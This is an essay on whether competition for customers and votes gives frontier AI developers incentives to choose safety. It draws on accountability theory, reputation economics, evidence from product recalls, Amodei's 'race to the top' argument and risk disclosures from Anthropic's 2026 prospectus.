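# Can competition for customers and votes make AI developers choose safety?

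## What does it mean to hold an AI developer accountable by choosing?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes these developers as a small group of competing private firms. Each regularly makes safety decisions, which are choices about training, testing, safeguarding, using, releasing or withdrawing a model that raise or lower the risk of harm. That harm may fall on the company, its customers, or people who have dealings with neither. Harm to this last group is called third-party harm.

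The public can put pressure on AI developers as customers, who choose among providers, and as voters, who choose among the politicians who write the rules for those providers. Neither choice gives anyone a say in whether a particular company should train or release a particular model. The hope is that companies will still take more care for fear of losing customers, and politicians for fear of losing office.

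### What accountability requires

In everyday use, "accountability" covers almost anything admirable in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared the concept to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrower definition. Under this definition, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which is a person or body that can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. These may be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation, and they may also be rewards. Someone other than the forum can impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament acts on it. But some consequence must be possible, or Bovens sees only the "non-committal provision of information".

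Clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced their king to grant in 1215, has all the parts of accountability, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (Andrew Kun, 2025) starts from it. The barons were to elect twenty-five of themselves as guardians of the charter. If the king or his officials broke it, four of the guardians would take the complaint to him or his chief justice and demand redress, backed by the threat of armed force.

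A customer of an AI company can judge it and impose a consequence by cancelling her subscription. But the company need not have explained anything to her beforehand, and she may have no way to question it. Bovens noticed the opposite problem in public agencies, which publish reports for their clients and set up client panels, although the clients often have no means of judging or sanctioning anyone. By his definition, a purchase alone is incomplete accountability, and so is a published safety report that no particular forum examines. He also distinguishes accountability from participation, because people participate before a decision is made, whereas an account normally comes afterwards.

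Leaving may still be an effective sanction, because actors often adjust their conduct when they expect a bad verdict. Bovens gives an example in a footnote, where school inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom put their reports on individual schools online. He found little evidence that many parents changed schools or complained because of the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to explain themselves in public. Bovens observed this but did not measure the effect, and the example concerns reputation rather than safety. Still, counting the customers who leave could understate how much the possibility of their leaving affects a developer's conduct.

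### Choosing who decides

The theory of democracy that best fits this kind of accountability comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. Its chapter *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* (Schumpeter 2006) attacks the idea that in a democracy the people decide the issues and elect representatives to carry out their will. Schumpeter argued that people disagree about the common good, down to ultimate values that no reasoning can reconcile. Even when they share an aim, such as health, they differ over what it requires, such as vaccination. He also argued that the typical citizen has no definite will on most national questions and puts less disciplined effort into them than into a game of bridge, where a mistake shows at once and everybody knows who made it.

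Schumpeter therefore reversed the classical order, so that citizens first choose leaders and the leaders then decide issues. He defined democracy as the arrangement in which individuals acquire the power to decide "by means of a competitive struggle for ...". "Voters do not decide issues," he wrote, and they normally control leaders only by refusing to re-elect them. He allowed that public revulsion occasionally forces a government into a particular action, but he thought this exceptional and contrary to the spirit of the democratic method.

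This is a form of procedural accountability, in which people choose or replace decision-makers through a fair procedure but have no say in the decisions themselves. By contrast, Clause 61 of Magna Carta let the barons object to a single act of the king but gave them no way to vote him out.

Schumpeter himself compared politics with markets. He argued that competition for leadership, like competition in business, is never completely absent and hardly ever perfect. Anyone is free to run for office in the same sense that anyone is free to start a textile mill, but few have the means to do either. A party's principles, like the brands a department store stocks, matter to its success but do not define it. His most useful parallel for AI is about motive. Producers feed and clothe people in the course of making profits, and parliaments pass laws in the course of a struggle for power. In both cases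 the social purpose is a by-product, so an explanation has to begin with what the competitors are trying to win. On this view, a developer that competes for revenue will supply safety where safety, or a reputation for it, helps bring in revenue. This need not be a gloomy conclusion, since profit-seeking firms do feed people.

Schumpeter also saw a limit to the comparison between consumers and voters. He thought consumers judge much better, because people who repeatedly buy shoes or food learn from the results, and in the long run no advertisement can keep a bad cigarette selling. Political decisions lack an equally good safeguard, since the public cannot try out many of the most important ones at leisure and at moderate cost, and their effects are harder to interpret. A chatbot subscriber soon finds out whether it writes usable code, but daily use does not teach her whether its maker took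 enough precautions before training a more powerful successor, so on that question she is probably closer to Schumpeter's voter than to his consumer.

Competition for votes might therefore work exactly as Schumpeter describes and still produce bad policy. The economist Richard Langlois (2026) makes this point, though he also reads Schumpeter as optimistic, perhaps unreasonably so, that political competition weeds out bad policies in the long run. Schumpeter is less hopeful in his chapter on the classical doctrine, where he grants that the public may come round to sensible opinions in time but replies that history "consists of a succession of short-run situations", any of which may permanently change the course of events. That objection applies to AI if a single model could do lasting damage.

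### Leaving and objecting

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways people can respond when an organisation disappoints them. Exit means leaving, as when a customer switches to a competing product or a member resigns. Voice means staying and pressing for something better. Choosing among providers or parties is mostly exit, which conveys little information. A developer whose subscriptions fall has to guess whether customers disliked the price, the quality of the answers or its safety record. Customers who complain tell the developer what is wrong, but it can ignore them if doing so has no consequences.

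Exit is also much harder for some people than for others. Langlois notes that citizens cannot leave a state as easily as shareholders can leave a company, and cannot sell their votes either. An individual subscriber to an AI service can usually leave as easily as a shareholder, but a business that has built its own software around one model has more to lose by leaving. Third parties cannot leave because they never signed up. *Exit strategies*, in the magazine strategy+business, quotes Hirschman's view that dissatisfied customers or members have only voice where exit is unavailable. Third parties are in an even weaker position, because the company cannot lose them as customers when they object.

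*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a formal model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, and tests it on tweets to major US airlines. Airlines received more tweets when their punctuality got worse, especially in markets where they operated a large share of the flights. This result may not carry over to frontier AI, although that market is also concentrated, because customers have no signal comparable to a late flight when an AI company cuts short its testing.

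### Two chains and six decisions

Customers influence a developer directly by paying or not paying, and the developer responds. Voters influence it through a longer chain. They elect politicians, who make rules that bind developers, usually with an agency or a court to apply them. Bovens describes the public part of such a chain as a series of delegations, from voters to representatives to ministers to officials, in which each party accounts to the one that delegated power to it. An AI company is not part of that series, because no voter or minister delegated power to it. It answers to a court or regulator to the extent that a rule requires it to.

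Kun writes that neither chain is currently strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable, though he asserts this more than he demonstrates it. By contrast, market pressure makes manufacturers of networking equipment submit to compatibility tests, because nobody will buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices, and the law makes car companies accept roadworthiness inspections. Kun is also writing about products, but much of what matters for safety happens before there is a product. The table lists the main safety decisions in the order a developer normally faces them.

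| Safety decision | What the developer settles | What customers can do | What voters can do through rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Whether to build a more capable model, and with what precautions | Nothing about the new model, which does not exist yet; customers of older models can leave if they hear of the plan | Set conditions on training in advance |
| Testing | Which dangers to look for, and what finding would stop the project | Ask for results before they buy, if the company will share them | Require tests, or access for outside testers |
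| Internal deployment | Whether to use the model in the company's own work, before or without selling it | Nothing about that model; again, they can only leave the older ones | Regulate internal use, provided the law covers more than products on sale |
| Release | Who gets access, and with what safeguards | Accept or refuse the model | Set conditions for release, or forbid it |
| Monitoring | How closely to watch for faults and misuse, and how fast to respond | Report or leave over faults they meet, though they rarely see other people's misuse | Require monitoring and reports of incidents |
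| Withdrawal | When to restrict a model or take it away | Leave over a dangerous model, or over the loss of one they rely on | Give a regulator or court the power to order it |

A developer decides on the training run, early testing and any internal deployment before customers can accept or refuse the model. Some models may never go on sale. If someone steals a dangerous model while the company is still testing it, a boycott would come too late. Customers can influence these early decisions only if the developer anticipates their reaction, which is how the parents influenced the head teachers. The developer has to expect that customers will find out what it did and care, and that enough of them will act on it. Customers can respond directly only to the release decision, and by then the company has already spent the money on training.

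Voters can in principle reach every row of the table, but only imprecisely and slowly. They vote for a whole programme of government, and the rules it makes cover classes of decisions, so they can't vote to stop one particular model. Schumpeter observed that even strong and definite public wishes can stay latent for decades until a politician finds a use for them. He added that government and opposition sometimes tacitly leave an issue alone, typically because it is technically difficult or because they fear it will divide people. He was writing about the parliaments of his own day, but both reasons could plausibly apply to AI safety.

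Cohen and Suzor distinguish between rivals who may compete for an incumbent's place and challenges that citizens may bring against particular decisions before courts and ombudsmen. Both chains rely on choosing, which provides rivals but no way to challenge a particular decision. Companies have also run schemes for public input, but Cohen and Suzor note that the company generally controls the questions and what happens to the answers.

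### A fair procedure and a safe result

People who argue about accountability often treat two questions as one. The first is whether a procedure is legitimate, meaning that those who live under a decision have good reason to accept it because of how the decision-makers gained their power and can lose it. The second is whether the procedure leads to good decisions. Schumpeter separated the two with the example of Napoleon, who as First Consul ran what amounted to a military dictatorship. In 1801 Napoleon made a settlement with the pope that calmed the religious conflict left over from the Revolution. Schumpeter thought the settlement gave the French what they wanted, and that no democratic process could have delivered it because neither the anticlericals nor the Catholics would have conceded enough voluntarily. Nobody can check whether a democratic process would have failed, but the example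 still shows that the questions are separate, since a government that nobody could vote out produced a result that most people welcomed.

The same can happen with AI. A developer could win its customers honestly, obey every law passed by a freely elected legislature and still release a model that helps someone cause a disaster. Another developer, with no rivals and no one to answer to, could be cautious because its founders happen to be cautious. There are sound reasons to dislike the second arrangement, but they concern its legitimacy. Whether competition leads developers to choose safety has to be judged by its results, not by how fair it is.

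Judging the results of accountability requires a standard, which accountability itself does not supply. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), the philosopher Theodore Lechterman counts elections and market forces among the mechanisms of accountability, but concludes that accountability mainly serves to check compliance with standards that people have settled by other means. It also matters who is entitled to an account. Lechterman cites a finding by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. An AI company could likewise satisfy all its paying customers and still be unaccountable to other people its decisions affect. The right standard for assessing competition is therefore whether a safety decision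 lowers the risk of harm, counting harm to third parties as much as harm to customers.

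## What is the best case that competition makes developers safer?

The case for competition requires only that a developer lose more from carelessness than it saves, whatever its intentions. Economists worked out when this holds for ordinary products long before companies sold chatbots, and much of the argument about AI follows the same reasoning.

### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would make a firm keep its promises if no court enforced them. In their model, buyers cannot tell before paying whether a product exceeds the minimum quality. A firm can therefore charge for high quality and deliver the minimum, and its managers have no moral objection to doing so. If it cheats, every buyer finds out by the next period and never buys from it again. The firm has to weigh the extra profit from one period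 of cheating against the profit it would lose on all later sales.

Suppose an honest firm earns a profit of H every year, a cheating firm earns D in its single year of cheating, and the interest rate is r. An endless stream of H is worth H/r today, and D at the end of the year is worth D/(1 + r). The firm keeps its promise if

H/r > D/(1 + r).

At an interest rate of 5%, cheating is profitable only if D is more than 21 times H, so reputation is a powerful deterrent. It is weaker for a firm that cares less about the future. At a rate of 50%, which might apply to a company desperate for cash, cheating is profitable if D is more than three times H.

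The condition also requires H to be well above zero. Under textbook perfect competition the price falls to cost, so a firm earns nothing beyond its costs by being honest, and it always cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality, so good products never reach the market. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers have to pay a premium to give the seller something to lose, and they compare this premium to "protection money". They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals. Even the best case for competition therefore supports only a limited amount of it. Customers need rivals they can switch to, but a price war that wiped out margins would also remove a firm's reason to protect its reputation.

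High margins normally attract new firms that undercut the old ones. In the model, undercutting fails because buyers take a low price as a sign that the seller has little to lose. Firms compete instead by spending on things that would be worthless if they cheated, such as advertising or a carpet cut to fit one shop. The part of this spending that a firm could not recover by selling up works like a bond, which it forfeits if it breaks its promise. A frontier developer partly fits this description. If customers left, it could rent out its computers, but it could probably not recover what it had spent on training its AI model. Klein and Leffler add that a firm expecting demand to grow needs a smaller premium because it has more future sales to lose, which helps the case for AI.

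The bond fails if everyone knows when the firm will make its last sale. The firm will cheat in that final period, so buyers will then pay only for minimum quality. That removes the firm's reason to be honest in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The bond can hold if the end date is uncertain. Still, a developer whose leaders believed that the next two or three years would settle the contest would have less reason to protect its reputation for the years after.

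Klein and Leffler also assume that all buyers find out about cheating. Lapses in safety are harder to spot, so a version of the condition that is useful for AI has to include the chance of discovery. A developer takes care if

chance of discovery × profit lost on discovery > saving from skimping.

In an invented example, a developer earns a margin of $5 billion a year and could save $200 million a year by skimping on safety. If customers found out, it would lose 20% of its margin for two years, or $2 billion. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $200 million, equal to the saving, so the developer has no financial reason to prefer either course. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss falls to $100 million and the developer skimps. Changing the figures one at a time shows what the result depends on. The table ignores interest.

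| Change to the example | Profit lost on discovery | Chance of discovery at which skimping stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | 10% |
| Price competition cuts the yearly margin to $1 billion | $0.4 billion | 50% |
| The developer loses half its margin for two years | $5 billion | 4% |
| The developer loses 20% of its margin for ten years | $10 billion | 2% |

So if profit margins are high and customers are unforgiving, even a small chance of exposure could keep a developer careful. But the condition doesn't include the harm itself, so a lapse that could injure thousands of outsiders deters the developer only to the extent that it would lose business as a result.

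### What recalls have cost

Car recalls give some idea of how large the penalty is. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied share prices around recall announcements and found that shareholders lost more than the recalls directly cost. The extra loss could reflect damage to the company's reputation. Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis that reviews this work, puts their estimate at 2.48% of the share price over the eleven trading days around the announcement.

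Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the earlier study in a paper with the same title, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. They reclassified the data and dropped recalls that overlapped with one another. By Stephan's account, that left 29 recalls, only one of which had a significant effect on its company's shares. The average loss was 0.31%, too small to distinguish from chance.

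The gap between the two estimates is large enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose investors value the developer in the example at twenty times its yearly margin, or $100 billion. A 2.48% fall would cost its shareholders about $2.5 billion, so an 8% chance of discovery would be enough to deter skimping. A 0.31% fall would cost them $310 million, and the chance would have to be about 65%. Stephan also analysed 201 recalls from 1980 to 2016, each of more than 250,000 vehicles, and found no significant average effect. This finding supports the sceptics, but it comes from an undergraduate thesis and should not settle the matter.

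Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied 91 large recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at beforehand. Compared with their normal movement, share prices fell by 0.64% over the day before the announcement and the day itself, then rose by 1.11% about a week later. Bromiley and Marcus acknowledge that the rebound may be an anomaly. When they split the recalls by period, the fall was significant only in 1977–78, when the US road-safety regulator enforced the recall programme so hard that carmakers recalled more cars than they built. Chrysler was then at risk of bankruptcy and Ford was in the middle of a safety scandal, which may explain part of the result. Still, investors punished carmakers most when a regulator was active, which counts against the idea that the market can replace regulation.

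All of these studies could understate the penalty. A recall announcement moves the share price only to the extent that investors didn't expect it. If they expect a carmaker to have two or three big recalls a year, its shares already sell for less, and each announcement changes the price little. But a penalty deters managers only if they notice it. Bromiley and Marcus point out that someone who works on one product sees only a few recalls, not the average effect. The share price rose in about 40% of their cases, and on 64% of the recall days the *Journal* carried other news about the same company, so a manager could hardly have told how the recall had affected the price.

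Bromiley and Marcus then compared the penalty with the gain, using a condition like the one in the example and figures from the Ford Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank. A federal investigation in 1978 counted 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries. Fixing the tank before sale would have cost $11 to $23 a car, and Ford had rushed the Pinto to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43. They estimate that a company selling 1.5 million such cars gained between $5.3 million and $21 million, after legal costs, by skipping the repair and launching early. They estimate that the recall cost between $33.8 million and $150.8 million. Most of that range comes from lost sales and the bonuses Ford paid dealers to keep selling, which they put at between $1 million and $98 million.

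On those figures, the defect stopped being profitable once the chance of a recall reached somewhere between about 4% and 62%. Bromiley and Marcus conclude that the market does not deter a company from selling defective cars unless enforcement is vigorous and the company has strong reason to expect a recall. The early launch was also worth more than half as much as the saving on repairs. A developer that cuts its testing short likewise spends less and sells sooner.

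*Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) is more favourable to reputation, but only up to a point. Jovanovic fitted a model to recall data and share prices and estimated that reputation accounts for 8.3% of a firm's value, so a firm has a good deal to lose. But in the same model, reputation alone leaves welfare at 26% of the best attainable level. Adding a tax on recalls and a steady subsidy to the firm would close the gap.

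Customers do not always punish the firm at fault either. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007, many of them over lead paint, according to *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls* (2009), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) found that the recalls also hurt manufacturers that had recalled nothing, while a manufacturer that recalled one type of toy suffered no disproportionate loss on its other types. If a careless rival's mistakes hurt careful firms, being careful protects them less. The careful firms then have a reason to press the rival to improve, but this makes customers safer only if those firms have some way to press it.

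### Markets as the default

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. Chilson and Rinehart, of the Center for Growth and Opportunity, replied in a *Public Interest Comment* that a working system already exists. They call markets "the primary source of accountability" because a company that fails its customers loses them to rivals. Bad reviews, a damaged reputation and demands for information push the company to improve before that happens. Investors and business customers also apply pressure, and general law supplements it.

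On this view, the market itself supplies audits and safety certificates. Developers pay for audits because their customers want reassurance, and new firms are set up to sell them. Chilson and Rinehart cite the surge in new organisations offering AI certification as evidence that entrepreneurs will meet this demand. Certification adds to the argument from reputation. Klein and Leffler found that cheating is less of a problem the more buyers can verify about quality before they pay, so a trustworthy certificate would make safety depend less on catching developers afterwards.

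Chilson and Rinehart concede that markets can fail when a company knows far more about its product than the customer does, or when harm falls on third parties, but they treat these cases as exceptions. They argue that before intervening, a government should show that a failure exists or is likely to, and that its remedy would do better. Otherwise, mandatory audits might drive out small competitors or shift a developer's attention from its users to compliance. This burden of proof is sensible where mistakes are small and reversible, but less so where the first clear demonstration of a market failure could be a catastrophe.

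To show that regulation often achieves little, they cite experiments in which simpler explanations of privacy risks barely changed what users understood or were willing to share. These experiments also weaken their own case. If customers ignore clear information that the law requires, they may well ignore the same information when a company volunteers it, and then transparency would do little to make the market safer.

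The International Center for Law & Economics told the same inquiry that law should deal with concrete harms case by case, and that regulators should take the benefits of AI as seriously as the risks. It compares AI with photography, where the law punishes people who film others in secret but has no general accountability scheme for cameras. This argument is about which laws to have and does not show that competition makes developers careful. Case-by-case law does fill a gap in the market argument by providing a way to deal with harm that customers overlook, though courts mostly act after the harm has happened.

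### Buyers who have to answer for what they buy

Large organisations may come closer than individual subscribers to the well-informed buyers in Klein and Leffler's model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) explains why such buyers might pay for safety. It argues that frontier AI makes money only when organisations use it in real decisions, such as approving a loan or diagnosing a patient. The organisation must then defend the decision, for example to the patient or to a bank regulator. If nobody can show who checked the system and who could have stopped it, the organisation either deploys it slowly or deploys it and hopes nothing goes wrong. A developer that can show these things lets its customers deploy AI faster, so it should win their business.

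To make such claims checkable, Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to state publicly who inside the company can stop the training or deployment of a model, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check the work. In each answer, the developer would have to name a person, give a date and include a number that others could measure. It would also have to describe a stop that someone has used or tested, or admit that there has been none. Buyers could demand these answers before signing a contract. Because the answers cover training as well as deployment, buyers would gain some influence over decisions a developer makes long before it has anything to sell.

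This is probably the most promising version of the market argument, because it gives the buyer a selfish reason to care. But Rosenbacke and colleagues offer no data on what business buyers ask for. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the demand they describe. All four admit that the effect "is not automatic". If buyers, insurers and investors don't ask for better governance, the first developer to adopt it pays for it and gets nothing in return. Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect much of what developers publish to be "fluent, plausible and impossible to check".

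A buyer's interest in safety may also be narrower than the public's. A bank needs to show its regulator that a model treats loan applicants properly, but good records of this are very little evidence that the developer can contain an experimental model the bank will never use. Buyers would have to insist on answers about risks to other people, and the need to defend their own decisions gives them only a weak reason to do so.

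### The race to the top

A reputation discourages a company from doing worse than it promised, but gives it no particular reason to promise more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how competition might lead companies to promise more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls this process a "Race to the Top". He means that one developer adopts a responsible practice, shows that it works and gains from it, and its rivals then copy it to keep up. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques that the developer publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. The term does not refer to rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe version.

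Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he writes that many joined because of some responsible or positive practice the company was known for. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

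Recruits may well influence a developer more than subscribers do. When they turn a company down, it learns why, so they combine what Hirschman called exit and voice. Skilled researchers are scarce, and they can judge a developer's precautions better than most customers can. The company also needs them to train a model, before customers have a product to refuse.

But the evidence is thin. It comes from a chief executive recalling his own company's strategy, and he does not name the practices or say how often rivals adopted them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, likes the dynamic and thinks its effects are usually good. But he suspects that some candidates praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. The mechanism spreads whatever practices recruits value, so it produces safety only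 while sought-after candidates care about safety and can tell effective precautions from publicity.

A more serious difficulty is that a developer gets its rivals to follow mainly by being ahead of them. Amodei admits "a real tension here", because the race to the top works better for the leading company, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If he is right that even the best available practices are still badly inadequate, the improvement in safety doesn't justify the faster race to superintelligence.

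Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree partly about how far ahead a company has to be for a race to the top to work. Amodei writes in a footnote that it still works when the company is behind, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz sees that as a reason not to push the frontier at all, since a developer could give up the lead and keep some of its influence. Whether it should do so depends on how much influence it would lose and how much sooner dangerous capabilities would arrive if it stayed in front, and nobody has measured either. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record vindicates the strategy. Mowshowitz concludes from the same record that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

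Even Amodei does not claim that competition is enough. He accepts that commercial rivalry also drives a "very real" race to the bottom, and he offers the race to the top as a way to counteract it. In the same essay, he proposes legislation for all frontier developers, and Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

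## When do buyers' choices reward safety, and when do they not?

Fear of losing customers makes a developer careful only under four conditions. Buyers must be able to see how safe the product is. They must bear enough of the harm to care about it. They need a safer product to switch to, and the developer must lose their business soon enough for the loss to change what it does. Frontier AI comes close to meeting all four conditions for everyday faults, such as an assistant deleting a customer's files, but falls much further short for large accidents and serious misuse.

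### Observing safety

George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so all cars sell at a single price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average falls again. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and ¾p to a buyer, so no cars sell.

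Safeguards are a hidden quality of this kind. Customers can judge much else about the AI they buy, so the market doesn't collapse, but their choices don't reward safeguards.

Buyers can judge some qualities of a product only after using it, as a diner does with a meal. Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence good" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. For example, a driver whose mechanic replaces a part rarely learns whether the old one would have lasted.

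Safety against rare disasters is a credence good because customers nearly always have the same experience with a careless developer as with a careful one. Suppose the careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and the careful one has a 0.1% chance. The chance of going five years without a disaster is then about 95% for the careless developer and 99.5% for the careful one. A customer who initially thought a developer was 50% likely to be careful should raise that to only about 51% after five years without a disaster.

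Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, but AI developers often don't. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes a prospectus, which describes the investment and its risks. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that some of a model's capabilities may come to light only after release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic also says it cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Even a completely honest developer could therefore leave its customers unaware of what a model can do.

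### Harm to people who are not customers

Suppose an AI service has 100 million users, and a safeguard would cost $10 a year per user, or $1 billion in all. The safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by half a percentage point, reducing expected harm by $5 billion a year, five times the cost. But users would suffer only 2% of the harm, and the rest would fall on people with no connection to the service. The safeguard is then worth $100 million a year to users as a group, or $1 each, and none of them will pay $10 for it. Users would have to bear at least 20% of the harm for the safeguard to be worth its price to them.

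This calculation overstates how well the market rewards safety, because it treats users as though they decided together, when each one decides alone. Suppose every user who switches to a service with the safeguard removes an equal share of the risk. One switch then prevents $50 of expected harm worldwide, and the user's own part of that is about a hundred-millionth of a dollar. Even if the users as a group bore all of the harm, her part would be far less than a cent. She still faces almost all the same risk after leaving a careless developer, unlike a diner who protects herself by avoiding a dirty restaurant.

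The result depends on users caring only about themselves. A customer who minded harm to strangers as much as harm to herself would count the whole $50 of harm and gladly pay $10 to prevent it. Some people do buy on principle, and enough of them could make the safeguard profitable. But they would first have to know that it worked, and they mostly can't know this about safeguards against rare disasters.

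In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Noam Kolt (2024) argues that market forces are unlikely to deal with the risk of rare but extreme harms from AI, because these harms would fall on society at large rather than on the organisations that build AI. Such harms, which he calls algorithmic black swans, include the failure of a water system that an AI controls and the use of a drug-discovery tool to design chemical weapons.

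A developer would bear some of the cost of an accident through lost business and perhaps lawsuits. Insurance could in principle make it bear more. An insurer that had to pay for the accident would charge a careless developer a higher premium, the developer would raise its prices, and customers would have a selfish reason to prefer a careful rival. But Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If so, the price of an AI service will leave out much of the harm the service could do.

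### A safer product to switch to

Switching developers can be easy for buyers. For example, Amazon sells competing developers' models through a single platform, Bedrock (Fortune, 2026). Buyers have a harder time knowing whether the new model will be safer than the old one.

A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it can be for customers to choose the safer model. The US government had flagged some of Anthropic's models as dangerous because of a flaw that involved a jailbreak, a trick for getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that rivals' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Fortune reported that dozens of security executives had signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. If Anthropic and the executives were right, customers who left because of the flaw would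 have gained no safety, but ordinary customers had no practical way to tell whether they were right.

Customers can also choose only among existing developers. If all of them take too little care, customers can reward the least careless or do without AI, and doing without is expensive for a business whose competitors use it. A safer model may also be less capable, in which case customers have to give up some capability for a benefit they can't see.

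Even a clearly safer alternative would give the buyer limited protection, because the careless developer's model would remain available to everyone else, including people who might use it to attack her. NDTV Profit reports a related warning from Anthropic that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic's own precautions might not fully address.

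### A penalty that arrives in time

Some customers could quickly hurt a developer by leaving. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither has a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Buyers that large can ask questions that a subscriber can't, and the company would take a threat to leave seriously. But they may not use this power to promote safety. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* lists SpaceX and Microsoft among the customers on which Anthropic depends. SpaceX is also a rival, and Microsoft also supplies Anthropic with computing power, so either could have reasons to stay or leave that are unrelated to safety.

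How quickly customers react matters most where the harm is irreversible. If a company sells a faulty car, losing sales comes too late to help the first victims but may still protect later ones. If a model could do permanent damage on a large scale, customers would have to punish the developer for warning signs, such as a near miss during testing. They often won't hear of these, and by the time they do, the developer may already have trained the next model. According to CBS News, Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that new models could develop so quickly that it lacks the time to evaluate and safeguard them. Its customers would take even longer to react.

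Investors look further ahead than customers, and might in theory impose the penalty early by marking down a careless developer's shares. This doesn't work for the very worst outcomes, because no investor gains by preparing for an outcome in which every investment is worthless. In thezvi, Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone.

### An industry that shares a reputation

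Buyers who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones may blame all of them for one company's accident. Economists call this a collective reputation. Anthropic lists this risk in its prospectus, writing that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage". It says a public backlash and sweeping regulation could follow even if its own models were not at fault, as Boston 25 News reports.

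A shared reputation can make companies less careful or more so. Suppose there are five developers of equal size, and a serious incident at any one of them would cost each of the five $10 billion in lost business. A safeguard would cost one developer $300 million a year and cut its yearly chance of an incident by one percentage point. On average, that would save the industry $500 million a year, but the developer paying for the safeguard would save only $100 million. Left to itself, each developer free-rides, going without the safeguard and hoping that the others install theirs.

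But the other four would together gain $400 million if the fifth installed the safeguard, so they could pay the whole bill and still come out ahead. If all five installed it, each would pay $300 million and gain $500 million. They therefore have good reason to set common standards and police one another. They need the policing because any developer that quietly dropped its safeguard would save $300 million and lose only $100 million.

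Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found free-riding of this sort within restaurant chains. Belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep clean, but franchised branches, which independent owners run, tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. A chain can at least write hygiene rules into its franchise contracts and inspect the kitchens. AI developers also share a reputation, but they have no parent company that could do this.

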